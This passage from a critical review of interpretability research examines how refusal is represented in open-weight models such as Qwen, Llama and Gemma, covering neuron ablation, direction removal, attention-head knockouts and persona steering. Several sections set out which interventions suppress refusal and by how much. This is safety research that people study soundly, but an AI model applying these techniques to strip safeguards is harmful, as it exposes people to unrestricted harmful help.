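A more basic problem is that h already contains the output of all neurons in earlier layers. Of the 20 highest-ranked refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, 12 are in layers before the last, including the top-ranked one. The more these neurons support refusal, the larger the ratio's denominator becomes, and the more the circuit looks like routing. If the signs match, the model's ratio of 0.57 means that the last block supplies 0.57/1.57, or 36%, of the sum. Ablating the 50 neurons lowered the gap by 64%, so the ratio probably leaves out much of their effect.

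Liu and colleagues reply that the ratio measures the last layer's total contribution, including what attention passes on from earlier neurons. They add that a version using only the feed-forward block predicted the effect of ablation less well. But their formula contains only that block, so it is unclear which quantity produced their main result.

### Eight behaviours in one model

Liu and colleagues applied perturbation probing to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. For each, they chose a pair of token lists, which fixes d, and a pair of prompts that should differ in the behaviour. They ranked the neurons by signed importance and ablated the top 50.

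| Behaviour | Difference between the prompts | Change in gap | Ratio | Did later training oppose pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harm-related words misspelled | −64% | 0.57 | Yes |
| Sycophancy | False or true premise | −80% | 0.57 | Yes |
| Answering in English or Chinese | Language of the prompt | 0% | 0.20 | No |
| Factual recall | Name swapped | 0% | – | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Complex or simple question | 0% | – | No |
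| Detecting mathematics | Digits swapped | 0% | – | No |
| Using a tool | Tool or no tool | 0% | – | No |
| Writing code | Code or explanation | 0% | – | No |

Larger interventions on some of the last six also failed. Ablating 200 language neurons never produced Chinese, ablating 200 factual neurons made the model lose at most one of 16 answers, and amplifying the mathematics neurons changed nothing. Only two behaviours belong to the opposition class. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the 80% figure for sycophancy to ablating 200 neurons, not 50.

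The match between the last column and the ablation results is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues don't describe a test for opposition that is independent of the ablations. If someone had decided in advance which two behaviours later training opposed, the chance of picking the right pair at random would be 1 in 28. Liu and colleagues also label one case inconsistently. In the results table, they write that later training did not oppose pretraining on tool use, but in the discussion they write that it did and that attention carries the behaviour. If the discussion is correct, only two of three opposed behaviours depend on a few neurons. They allow for this by requiring that the opposition also be concentrated in FFN neurons, but only the ablation or the ratio can show whether it is in a given model.

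A circuit's class can also differ between models. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating the neurons for code made the model write more code. Liu and colleagues conclude that training had added neurons to suppress a habit of writing code. So the circuit for writing code would be an opposition circuit in that model and a routing circuit in Qwen3-4B.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the ablations may have separated simple decisions from complex ones, not opposed behaviours from unopposed ones. A model largely decides whether to refuse with its first word, "Sorry" or "Sure", and whether to be sycophantic with "No" or "Yes". The logit gap measures only that first word. Recalling a fact or working through a problem is not a two-way choice made at the first word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works for two-way decisions at the first token but finds only responding neurons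 for more complex behaviours. Language choice does not fit this explanation, because it is a two-way decision at the first word and ablation still had no effect.

The comparison for mathematics seems particularly weak. Swapping the digits in a sum changes the answer, but it is still a sum, so the comparison may not reveal any of the neurons that detect mathematics.

A behaviour can survive the ablation of neurons even if attention does not carry it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If facts are spread over many neurons, removing 50 or even 200 could leave the answers intact even if attention is not responsible. Ablating attention heads directly would help distinguish these explanations.

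### Does the old tendency return?

If the opposition account is right, the default should return when the opposing neurons are gone. For refusal, Liu and colleagues take the default to be compliance, but Qwen3-4B mostly gave warnings instead.

They answer that the ablation removed only the template and exposed a tendency, learned in pretraining, to warn about harm. This explains the replies but changes the claim. If pretraining had already taught the model to warn, safety training built on that tendency rather than opposing it. Liu and colleagues' finding that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaned weakly towards refusal even before instruction tuning also fits this account better than opposition. In Jain and colleagues' terms for further training, building on an existing tendency would be amplification.

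*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides related evidence that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Its case study used models with backdoors and other planted behaviours rather than models with ordinary refusal training, so the result makes reuse more plausible for refusal but doesn't test it.

Sycophancy fits the prediction better at first sight. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating ten neurons stopped the model from correcting false premises, so it returned to its default of agreeing with the user. Doubling the activations of ten neurons had the opposite effect.

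| Model | Test | Corrected before | Corrected after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 new false premises | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 52% | 88% |

When the user disputed a correct answer, ablating 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B stopped it from giving in at all, and ablating 50 in Qwen3-4B reduced how often it gave in from 60% to 16.7%. If the neurons oppose agreement, ablating them should have made the models give in more often.

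Liu and colleagues reconcile the results by proposing that the neurons make the model second-guess what came before. The model then corrects a false claim that opens the conversation, but apologizes when the claim follows its own correct answer. This account is reasonable, but the effect of such neurons depends on whose statement the model doubts, so they don't oppose agreement in general. One could test the account by having a user rightly challenge a wrong answer from the model. If the account is right, a model with these neurons ablated should stick to its mistake.

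They also suggest that opposition circuits undergo something like a phase transition, because some behaviour changed in jumps. As they ablated neurons one by one in Qwen3.5-2B, the number of corrections out of 16 fell from 14 to 13, then to 9, stayed at 9 for the next two neurons, and fell to 4 with the fifth. Ablating two of the neurons separately flipped one and two prompts, but ablating them together flipped five.

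A threshold can produce the same pattern without any interaction. If a prompt has a logit gap of 3 and two neurons each contribute 2 to it, removing either neuron leaves the answer unchanged, while removing both flips it. Measuring the logit gap after each removal would show whether the neurons interact.

### Switching languages by adding a direction

Although ablation had no effect on language, Liu and colleagues could still control it with the direction d. They took the difference between the output vectors of common Chinese and English tokens and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer, at the last token position, each time the model generated a token:

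h ← h + αd

Adding the direction made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese on 99.1% of 580 English prompts (95% confidence interval 98.0 to 99.6%). A reply counted as a success only if it contained more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct. Adding the direction in the first few layers produced garbage, adding it in the middle layers worked, and adding it later did nothing, presumably because earlier layers had already determined the language.

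These results show that a behaviour can resist neuron ablation and still depend on a single direction. So even if ablating neurons fails to break refusal, perturbing the residual stream might still break it.

The evidence that other behaviours resist a push is weaker. Liu and colleagues report no effect on mathematics, step-by-step reasoning, code or facts at strengths up to α = 30. But the output language began to switch only at about 30 and switched reliably only above 40, so a test that stopped at 30 could easily have missed an effect. The directions may differ in length, though, so the same α may not give the same size of push.

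Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment using directions computed from average activations, at strengths up to 100, with 20 prompts per behaviour. For mathematics, the best success rate was 10%, the same as without steering. The automatic labels for the other three behaviours were unreliable, and they plan to repeat the test with a language model as judge. So only the claim about mathematics has support from both methods.

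The two kinds of circuit also affect each other. At low strengths, the push towards Chinese widened the refusal gap, but at α = 50, the strength Liu and colleagues used for the 99.1% result, it cut the gap by about half. They warn about this coupling and advise caution with the method where safety matters.

### Which models can switch

Only 3 of 19 models switched languages properly, all of them from the Qwen family. Liu and colleagues name three conditions:

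- The model has bilingual training in English and Chinese.
- Its FFN/Skip ratio is between 0.3 and 1.1.
- A single direction can represent the behaviour.

The second condition seems to contradict the definition of a routing circuit, which requires a ratio below 0.2. Qwen3-4B's ratio for language is 0.20, but the injection results list its ratio as 0.57, the same as its ratio for refusal. If the condition refers to the refusal ratio, the contradiction disappears. But then it is unclear why the last layer's contribution to refusal should determine whether a push in the middle layers can change the language.

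Ratios for the same model also differ between parts of the paper.

| Model | Ratio in the injection results | Ratio elsewhere in the paper | Did injection work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.57 (refusal), 0.20 (language) | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.10 | 1.06 | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.14 | 0.32 | No |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.43 | 0.34 | No |

How well the range of 0.3 to 1.1 predicts switching depends on which reported ratios are used. With the ratios in the injection results, four bilingual models fall inside the range, and all of them switched except Qwen3.5-2B. None of the nine bilingual models outside it switched. That would be a fairly good rule, even though Liu and colleagues fitted it to the same models. With the ratios given elsewhere, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B also fall inside the range, and only three of the six models there switched.

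The third condition is hard to check separately. If the only evidence that a single direction can represent a behaviour is that pushing along it works, the condition cannot predict whether pushing will work.

### The fit across 13 models

The main evidence for the ratio is a comparison of 13 models. Liu and colleagues plotted each model's refusal ratio against the drop in its refusal gap after ablation, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation in the drops (R² = 0.81). The ratio might not predict the drop in a new model equally well.

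For seven of the models, the paper gives both numbers.

| Model | Ratio | Drop in refusal gap, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.20 | 39% |

A line through these seven points has an R² of only about 0.13. Within this group, a model's family predicts the drop better than its ratio does. Three Qwen models have ratios of 0.23, 0.57 and 1.06 but nearly the same drop, and both Llama models have drops of around 30%. In another analysis, the drop in Llama-3.2-3B was 39%, the same as in Gemma-3-4B, whose ratio is a third as large.

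The other six models could still lie close to the line. Including a few models in which ablation does nothing can also raise R² a lot. Ablation had no effect on refusal in Gemma-2-9B or the Gemma-4 model. If both had a ratio of zero, adding them to the seven would raise R² from 0.13 to about 0.47, but the ratio would be no better at ranking the models in which ablation works.

Liu and colleagues accept that model families depart from the line differently, and they attribute this to how developers carried out the later training, not to size. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B belong to the same generation and have ratios of 1.06 and 0.23, so the later training cannot be the whole explanation unless it differed between the two models.

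They argue that refusal in Gemma-2 is shielded from ablation because the model rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The rescaling also invalidates the simple formula for a neuron's coupling, so they propose estimating the coupling in such models by nudging each activation up and down. Shielding alone doesn't explain why ablating 200 neurons in Gemma-2-9B lowered the sycophancy gap by 58%, since the rescaling applies to both behaviours. The location of the refusal signal, or a failure to find the right neurons, must also matter.

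### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a test of the FFN/Skip ratio. In the nearest independent check, Herring and colleagues ranked neurons differently and ablated more of them. Refusals fell by an average of 78% in four Qwen models and 62% in four Llama models, which agrees with the finding that refusal in Qwen depends more on a few neurons. But the smallest drop, 36%, was in a Qwen model.

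Five models appear in both studies. Among them, the ratio barely predicts which lost the most refusals, though five models are too few to settle the question. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest ratio and lost the largest share of its refusals, 98%. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the lowest ratio (0.17), lost the second-largest share, 87%. The three models with ratios in between lost only 36 to 62%.

The model families compare differently when we count directions instead of neurons. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) ranks the main directions along which alignment shifts a model's activations, then removes the top k. Removing one direction was enough to break refusal in Gemma. The table shows the share of prompts that the other two models still refused.

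| Directions removed | Qwen | Llama | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

By this measure, refusal is most concentrated in Gemma, but Liu and colleagues could not break it in two of three Gemma models by ablating neurons. These findings are compatible because a signal along one direction can come from thousands of neurons or from attention heads. The results also depend on how directions are chosen. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing a single difference-in-means direction at one layer ended refusal in a Qwen model, but here removing the top-ranked direction left 92% of refusals in place.

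Other studies place refusal partly in attention, which by the two-class scheme should carry behaviours that training did not oppose. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that removing a single attention head from Llama-2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%. Frank reports that feed-forward blocks in Qwen3-8B make only about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal on politically sensitive prompts, and traces the start of the signal to an attention head.

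Frank's result is consistent with the ratio, because Liu and colleagues give Qwen3-8B a ratio of 0.08, well inside the routing range. Liu and colleagues also treat findings about heads and neurons as complementary. But if refusal is an opposition circuit in Qwen3-4B and a routing circuit in Qwen3-8B, the type of circuit cannot depend only on whether safety training opposed compliance, since it presumably did so in both models.

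*SafeNeuron* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that deactivating neurons that were strongly and consistently active during refusals made safety responses collapse. This offers some support for the prediction that the default returns. If the replies contained real harmful help, the result would fit the opposition account better than the warnings from Qwen3-4B do, but a count of lost refusals alone would not show whether they contained such help.

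### A fragility score for sale?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the ratio could measure how fragile a model's safety is. Unit 42 promotes the idea to security teams, who could compute the ratio in seconds and compare models without first running red-team campaigns, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

But the ratio predicts how far a logit gap falls when someone ablates chosen neurons, and a large fall doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. Qwen3-4B would score as fragile, yet after the ablation it complied with only 3 of 520 harmful requests. A low score could also make a model look safer than it is. Ablating neurons had no effect on refusal in Gemma-2-9B, but Arditi and colleagues stopped Gemma models from refusing by removing a single direction. Outsiders also could not compute the score for closed commercial models.

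Liu and colleagues propose a second score, circuit width, which measures roughly how many neurons must be ablated before ablating more adds little. A narrow circuit should be more fragile. Qwen3-4B has a width of 37 and Qwen2.5-7B a width of 284, so the smaller model is much more fragile by this score, although the larger model is more fragile by the ratio (0.57 against 1.06).

Unit 42's post reports that the ratio explained 81% of the variation in how vulnerable the models' safety was to a small targeted change, without mentioning the family differences or the thresholds chosen after the fact. It also presents amplification as a way to repair fragility, but as evidence it cites improved factual corrections in Qwen3.5-2B, not improved refusal.

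Palo Alto Networks sells external filters for language models, and the post ends by recommending its Prisma AIRS product and a paid security assessment. The post says the research shows that this layered protection is necessary, but the experiments did not test any filter. The commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and external filters may well be sensible for other reasons.

A useful fragility score would need a formula that is fixed in advance and tested on models that weren't used to choose it. The test should also count harmful answers under several kinds of perturbation, because a model that still refuses after losing 50 neurons may comply when someone removes one direction.

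## Recognising harm and choosing to refuse

On the suppression view, the refusal signal depends on the content of the request, so the model has to represent that content first. A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless instructions could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both. These possibilities cannot be distinguished using ordinary prompts, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

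### The end of the instruction and the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded the residual stream of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

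When Zhao and colleagues removed the chat template's closing tokens from harmful prompts, refusal rates fell in all three models, with the largest drop in Llama-3 8B (from 96.0% to 58.9%). Part of the refusal signal therefore seems to form while the model processes the template. However, prompts without these tokens also differ from those used in chat training, and the refusal counts rely on detecting stock phrases.

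To find out what each position represents, they averaged the activations on refused harmful instructions and on accepted harmless ones. They then scored other instructions by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

Here h is an instruction's activation and cos is cosine similarity. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered scored mostly on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it refused scored mostly on the harmless side. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed. So the earlier position seems to track harm, while the later one seems to track refusal.

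These scores are averages, so they don't show how often the pattern fails. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the instruction, averaged over layers, as a classifier.

| Model | Refusals with template tokens | Refusals without them | Answered harmful requests scored as harmful | Refused harmless requests scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
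| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama-3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered scored as harmless. In many of these cases, the model may have failed to recognise the harm rather than recognised it and answered anyway. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best threshold, and a different one could change the figures. With the threshold at zero, only Llama-2 shows a clear separation in both kinds of exception.

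### Steering, and a question that reverses the answer

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding the harm direction to the instruction's tokens at a single layer made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction in the same way made it refuse up to 100%. The harm direction worked much less well in the other two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

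Other work also finds a small overlap. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions separate in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a similar structure across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) covers a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward units for each token. At every layer of that model, the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction.

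Refusal can depend on harm even when their directions overlap only slightly. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream represents harm and the second represents refusal. If an FFN neuron responds to the first coordinate and writes to the second, it makes refusal depend entirely on harm, although the two directions are perpendicular.

The overlap also depends on where it is measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and a refusal direction from later in the computation. At the instruction token, the two directions had a cosine of 0.977 after rescaling, because they came from overlapping sets of prompts. When two directions come from different positions, the difference in position may therefore explain some of their separation.

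Since both directions cause refusals, ordinary steering cannot distinguish their roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. In this reply-inversion task, "No" means that the request is harmless, but it is also a typical way to refuse. A direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that triggers refusal wording should push it towards "No".

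| Request | Usual answer | Effect of the harm direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | "No" | Changes to "Certainly" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | "Certainly" | Changes to "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The results for the harm direction are more informative because the answers changed. An unchanged answer could mean that the push did not affect the judgement of harm, or that another effect of the push cancelled the change. Suppose "No" leads "Certainly" by 3 on a harmless request. A push that raised the judged harm by 4 would reverse the answer, but if it also raised refusal wording by 5, "No" would lead by 4. The refusal direction could therefore affect the judgement of harm without changing the answer in this test.

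*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tried to repeat the harm result, with mixed success. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none once the experiment matched the vector's length and added a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that a model can recognise harm and comply anyway. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the representation of refusal also changed little, when it should have changed if it records the decision. The training may instead have changed how later layers use both representations.

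### Harm features act on refusal features

If recognising harm leads to refusal, then changing the representation of harm should change the refusal signal further on. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers searched for a small set of autoencoder features that affected refusal. They called the features that appeared in every category's set refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama), and treated those specific to some categories as harm features.

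They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features on the closing template tokens. The refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing 100 times as many random features weakened them by 5% and 19%. The probability that the response began with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features.

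Multiplying by −3 turns an activation of 2 into −6, a change four times as large as switching it off. If the effect were linear, switching off the harm features would have weakened the refusal features by only 12 to 13%. The result shows that the harm features influence the refusal features, but it probably overstates how much of the refusal signal comes from them.

The way Yeo and colleagues selected features also limits what their experiment can show about separation. They began with features whose directions resembled the refusal direction, so they would have missed harm features perpendicular to it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such features exist.

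In a separate test on Llama, Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. This did little to break refusal, while changing the refusal features did much more. If the harm features lead to refusal through the refusal features, holding the refusal features fixed blocks that path, so we would expect little change even if the harm features are important.

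Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, computed which changes in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B would most increase activation along the refusal direction in later layers. On a question about laboratory work with bacteria, one of the top features concerned infectious disease. Strengthening it made the model refuse and mention a potentially dangerous pathogen.

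The method worked on all three prompts, but the researchers had written them to lie close to the border between refusal and compliance, where a small change is enough to switch the response. The reasons in the replies are also weaker evidence than the gradients, because adding the refusal direction directly produced refusals with plausible reasons too. A model may therefore begin to refuse and supply the reason afterwards.

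Models may also differ in what content they use to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes swapping activations between matched requests only along directions for moral content. In OLMo-3-7B, a swap along 16 such directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of that on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test gave 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone.

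Refusal in Llama seems to depend on a wider range of moral content than refusal in OLMo. The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs of requests, and the difference between judgement and refusal is not statistically secure. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain.

### Four ways to look for a gate

None of these experiments identifies which attention heads carry information about harm to the place where refusal begins. Frank combines four methods to search for these heads, using pairs of prompts in which one is sensitive and the other is a matched control. The prompts for Qwen3-8B concern Chinese political censorship, and only Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B received harmful requests.

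| Method | What Frank does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | Measures how far each head's output points towards refusal words and away from the control answer | Which heads write the refusal signal, but not what sets it off |
| Directional intervention | Reverses the part of a head's output that marks the content as sensitive | Whether that part affects the model's response |
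| Activation interchange | Swaps a head's activations between the paired prompts | Whether the head carries information specific to the prompt that affects the response |
| Knockout | Sets a head's output to zero and repeats the output attribution | Whether later heads depend on it |

Directional intervention and interchange use the same measure, ℓ, which is how unlikely the model finds the answer to the control prompt (its average negative log probability per token). The gap G is ℓ under the sensitive prompt minus ℓ under the control prompt. Interchange then gives two percentages:

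necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activation)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(control)] / G

For example, suppose ℓ is 3 under the sensitive prompt and 1 under the control prompt, so G = 2. If using the head's control activation under the sensitive prompt lowers ℓ from 3 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5%. If using its sensitive activation under the control prompt raises ℓ from 1 to 1.02, its sufficiency is 1%. Frank calls a head a candidate gate if its necessity and sufficiency are both positive, and an amplifier if it has necessity but little sufficiency.

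The methods ranked Qwen3-8B's heads differently. The head eventually identified as the gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 by output attribution on 120 pairs, and sixth by directional intervention on a smaller set of 24. It had the strongest combined result in the interchange test, but Frank ran that test on only ten heads, so the search could have missed a stronger trigger. In each of the other two models, one head came first in both directional intervention and interchange.

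The knockout tested whether later heads depended on the gate. The table counts how many of them contributed less to refusal without it.

| Model | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency | Later heads that weakened | Later heads that strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 | 1 |

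The counts include only heads whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which leaves one head in Phi-4-mini unresolved. Most of the tested heads depended on the gate. But one head in each model contributed more to refusal after the knockout, and in Phi-4-mini it was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. If that head simply strengthened the gate's signal, its contribution should have fallen. It may have compensated for the missing gate, as the features did in Prakash and colleagues' experiments.

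An additional check in Qwen3-8B compared the gate with ten random heads at similar depths, on 20 pairs. Knocking out the gate suppressed the later contributions by 10.5%, while knocking out a random head suppressed them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The gate would rank first among the eleven heads by chance one time in eleven.

By an automated count, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts in the first place. It gave some other reply more often, so the measurements in this model mostly show how its response differs from the control answer. Frank screened nine more models and found candidate heads in each, but did not run the knockout on them.

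### What happens to the replies

The internal effects of removing the gate did not carry over to what the models wrote. In Frank's first screen of Phi-4-mini, the model refused all 30 prompts both before and after the gate was removed. Refusals fell substantially only when he intervened on 26 heads across several layers. In a second test, people who did not know which intervention had produced each reply judged whether it was a refusal.

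| Heads targeted in Phi-4-mini | First screen (automated) | Second test (human-scored) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate alone | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Group in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Group in a later layer | – | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across layers | – | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected groups of heads changed only one of 30 refusals.

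The human scores are reliable labels, since the two annotators agreed on 194 of 198 replies. Frank chose this subset after generating the replies, though without looking at their content or scores. The large fall with ten heads shows that refusal in Phi-4-mini depends on heads in several layers. But none of the six conditions targeted ten random heads, so some of the fall could come from general disruption. The labels also don't show whether the other replies gave harmful help.

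Part of a model can be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 2, and the gate contributes 3 while other routes contribute 4. Removing the gate leaves 4, so the model still refuses. If the gate and the other routes are all blocked, restoring only the gate raises the signal to 3, so the model refuses again.

Frank has some evidence of this in Phi-4-mini. He disguised requests so that the gate hardly responded, and an automated classifier found no refusals among 120 replies. When he inserted the gate's activation from the undisguised request, the classifier counted 58 refusals. The same test restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had rarely refused the undisguised prompts either. Nobody checked these counts by hand.

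The behavioural results fit a trigger with several alternative routes better than a single switch. They also count against the simplest barrier view.

### A compliant persona

Refusal may also fail after the model has computed the signal for it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to adopt that trait with those under opposite instructions. They added it at one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tried to restore refusal on 313 harmful prompts.

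| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Added, with the refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
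| Added, with the refusal direction added six layers earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the output. They emphasise the recovery to 96.8% in Llama, but this comes from removing the direction immediately after adding it, which mostly undoes the intervention. The recovery from removing it two layers later is better evidence, because it shows that the persona's effect still depended largely on that direction. Four layers later, much of the effect must have spread to other directions or already influenced later components.

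Adding the refusal direction earlier did not help, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the suppression happens downstream. But in Llama, one safety classifier marked 98.1% of the replies in this condition as unsafe, while a second judge gave them an average harmfulness score close to zero. The early addition may have caused a separate failure, as Zhong and Li acknowledge.

The steered replies were also often unusable. In Llama, 56% were degenerate and 42% bypassed refusal. Even without steering, 26% of Qwen's replies were labelled degenerate, which raises doubts about the labels. The benchmark also lacks a control that steers with a random vector of the same length, which is needed because Korznikov and colleagues found that long random vectors can break refusal.

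The angle between the persona vector and the refusal direction also doesn't show whether the vector simply cancels refusal. The cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, far from the −1 of exactly opposite directions. But a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 still lowers the refusal component by 1.8, and whether that is enough to cancel refusal depends on how large the component was. The experiments show that a late perturbation can suppress refusal, but they are weaker evidence that a model's persona normally determines whether it refuses.

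### Does an attention gate contradict an opposition circuit?

Frank's gate is an attention head in the middle layers, while Liu and colleagues' opposition circuit consists of feed-forward neurons near the output. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Frank doesn't claim to have found the only source of refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward blocks make about 61% of the direct contribution on prompts about a single topic, far more than their share on varied prompts. Knocking out some of these blocks also changed one of his internal measures more than knocking out the gate did.

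*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also finds that both feed-forward blocks and attention heads contribute. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of what is written at the decision position in OLMo-3 and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest attention head in OLMo-3 accounts for 11.7% of the measured effect, and reaching 80% takes 67 heads. These figures are consistent with the finding that a few late neurons control the wording of refusals in Qwen3-4B, but not with the stronger claim that such neurons are the only source of the opposing signal.

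In this architecture, only attention can carry information about a dangerous word to the position where the reply begins, so some attention head must act before any FFN refusal circuit at that position. It is still unclear whether one head matters much more than the rest, but Phi-4-mini's replies suggest that none does.

This suggests that the gate is more likely to be an earlier stage of the same computation, but nobody has connected it to those neurons. Frank studied political prompts in Qwen3-8B, while Liu and colleagues found their 50 neurons using harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. A direct test would find a candidate gate in Qwen3-4B, replace its activation on a harmful request with its activation on a harmless one, and measure the 50 neurons' activations. If the gate drives the neurons, their activations should move towards the values they take on the harmless request, and restoring their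 original activations should bring back the refusal wording. If the neurons hardly respond, the two mechanisms work in parallel.

A link between them would also weaken the division into two circuit classes, because a single refusal would involve both. Attention would route the information about harm, and late neurons would counteract compliance.

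## What safety training changes inside the model

Most of the experiments so far examined finished chat models. Comparing a model before and after safety training gives more direct evidence on the dispute between the barrier and suppression views, because both are claims about what that training added.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) made an early comparison of a model before and after training, though it studied toxic language rather than refusal. Lee and colleagues found FFN neurons that push GPT-2 medium, a small model that predates chat assistants, towards toxic words, then used DPO to make its text less toxic. DPO barely changed the vectors these neurons write, but small changes elsewhere shifted the neurons' inputs and made them less active. Making the neurons easier to activate brought the toxic language back. Lee and colleagues concluded that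 DPO had bypassed rather than removed what the model learned in pretraining.

Suppose a neuron adds 2 units towards a toxic word for each unit of its activation. If training lowers the activation from 3 to 0.5, the contribution falls from 6 to 1, but raising the activation again restores the old behaviour. This is evidence against removal. It doesn't look much like a barrier either, because training weakens the tendency itself instead of adding a separate mechanism to block it. The result is only suggestive for refusal, since avoiding toxic words is different from declining a request and GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions.

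### Safety training on synthetic data

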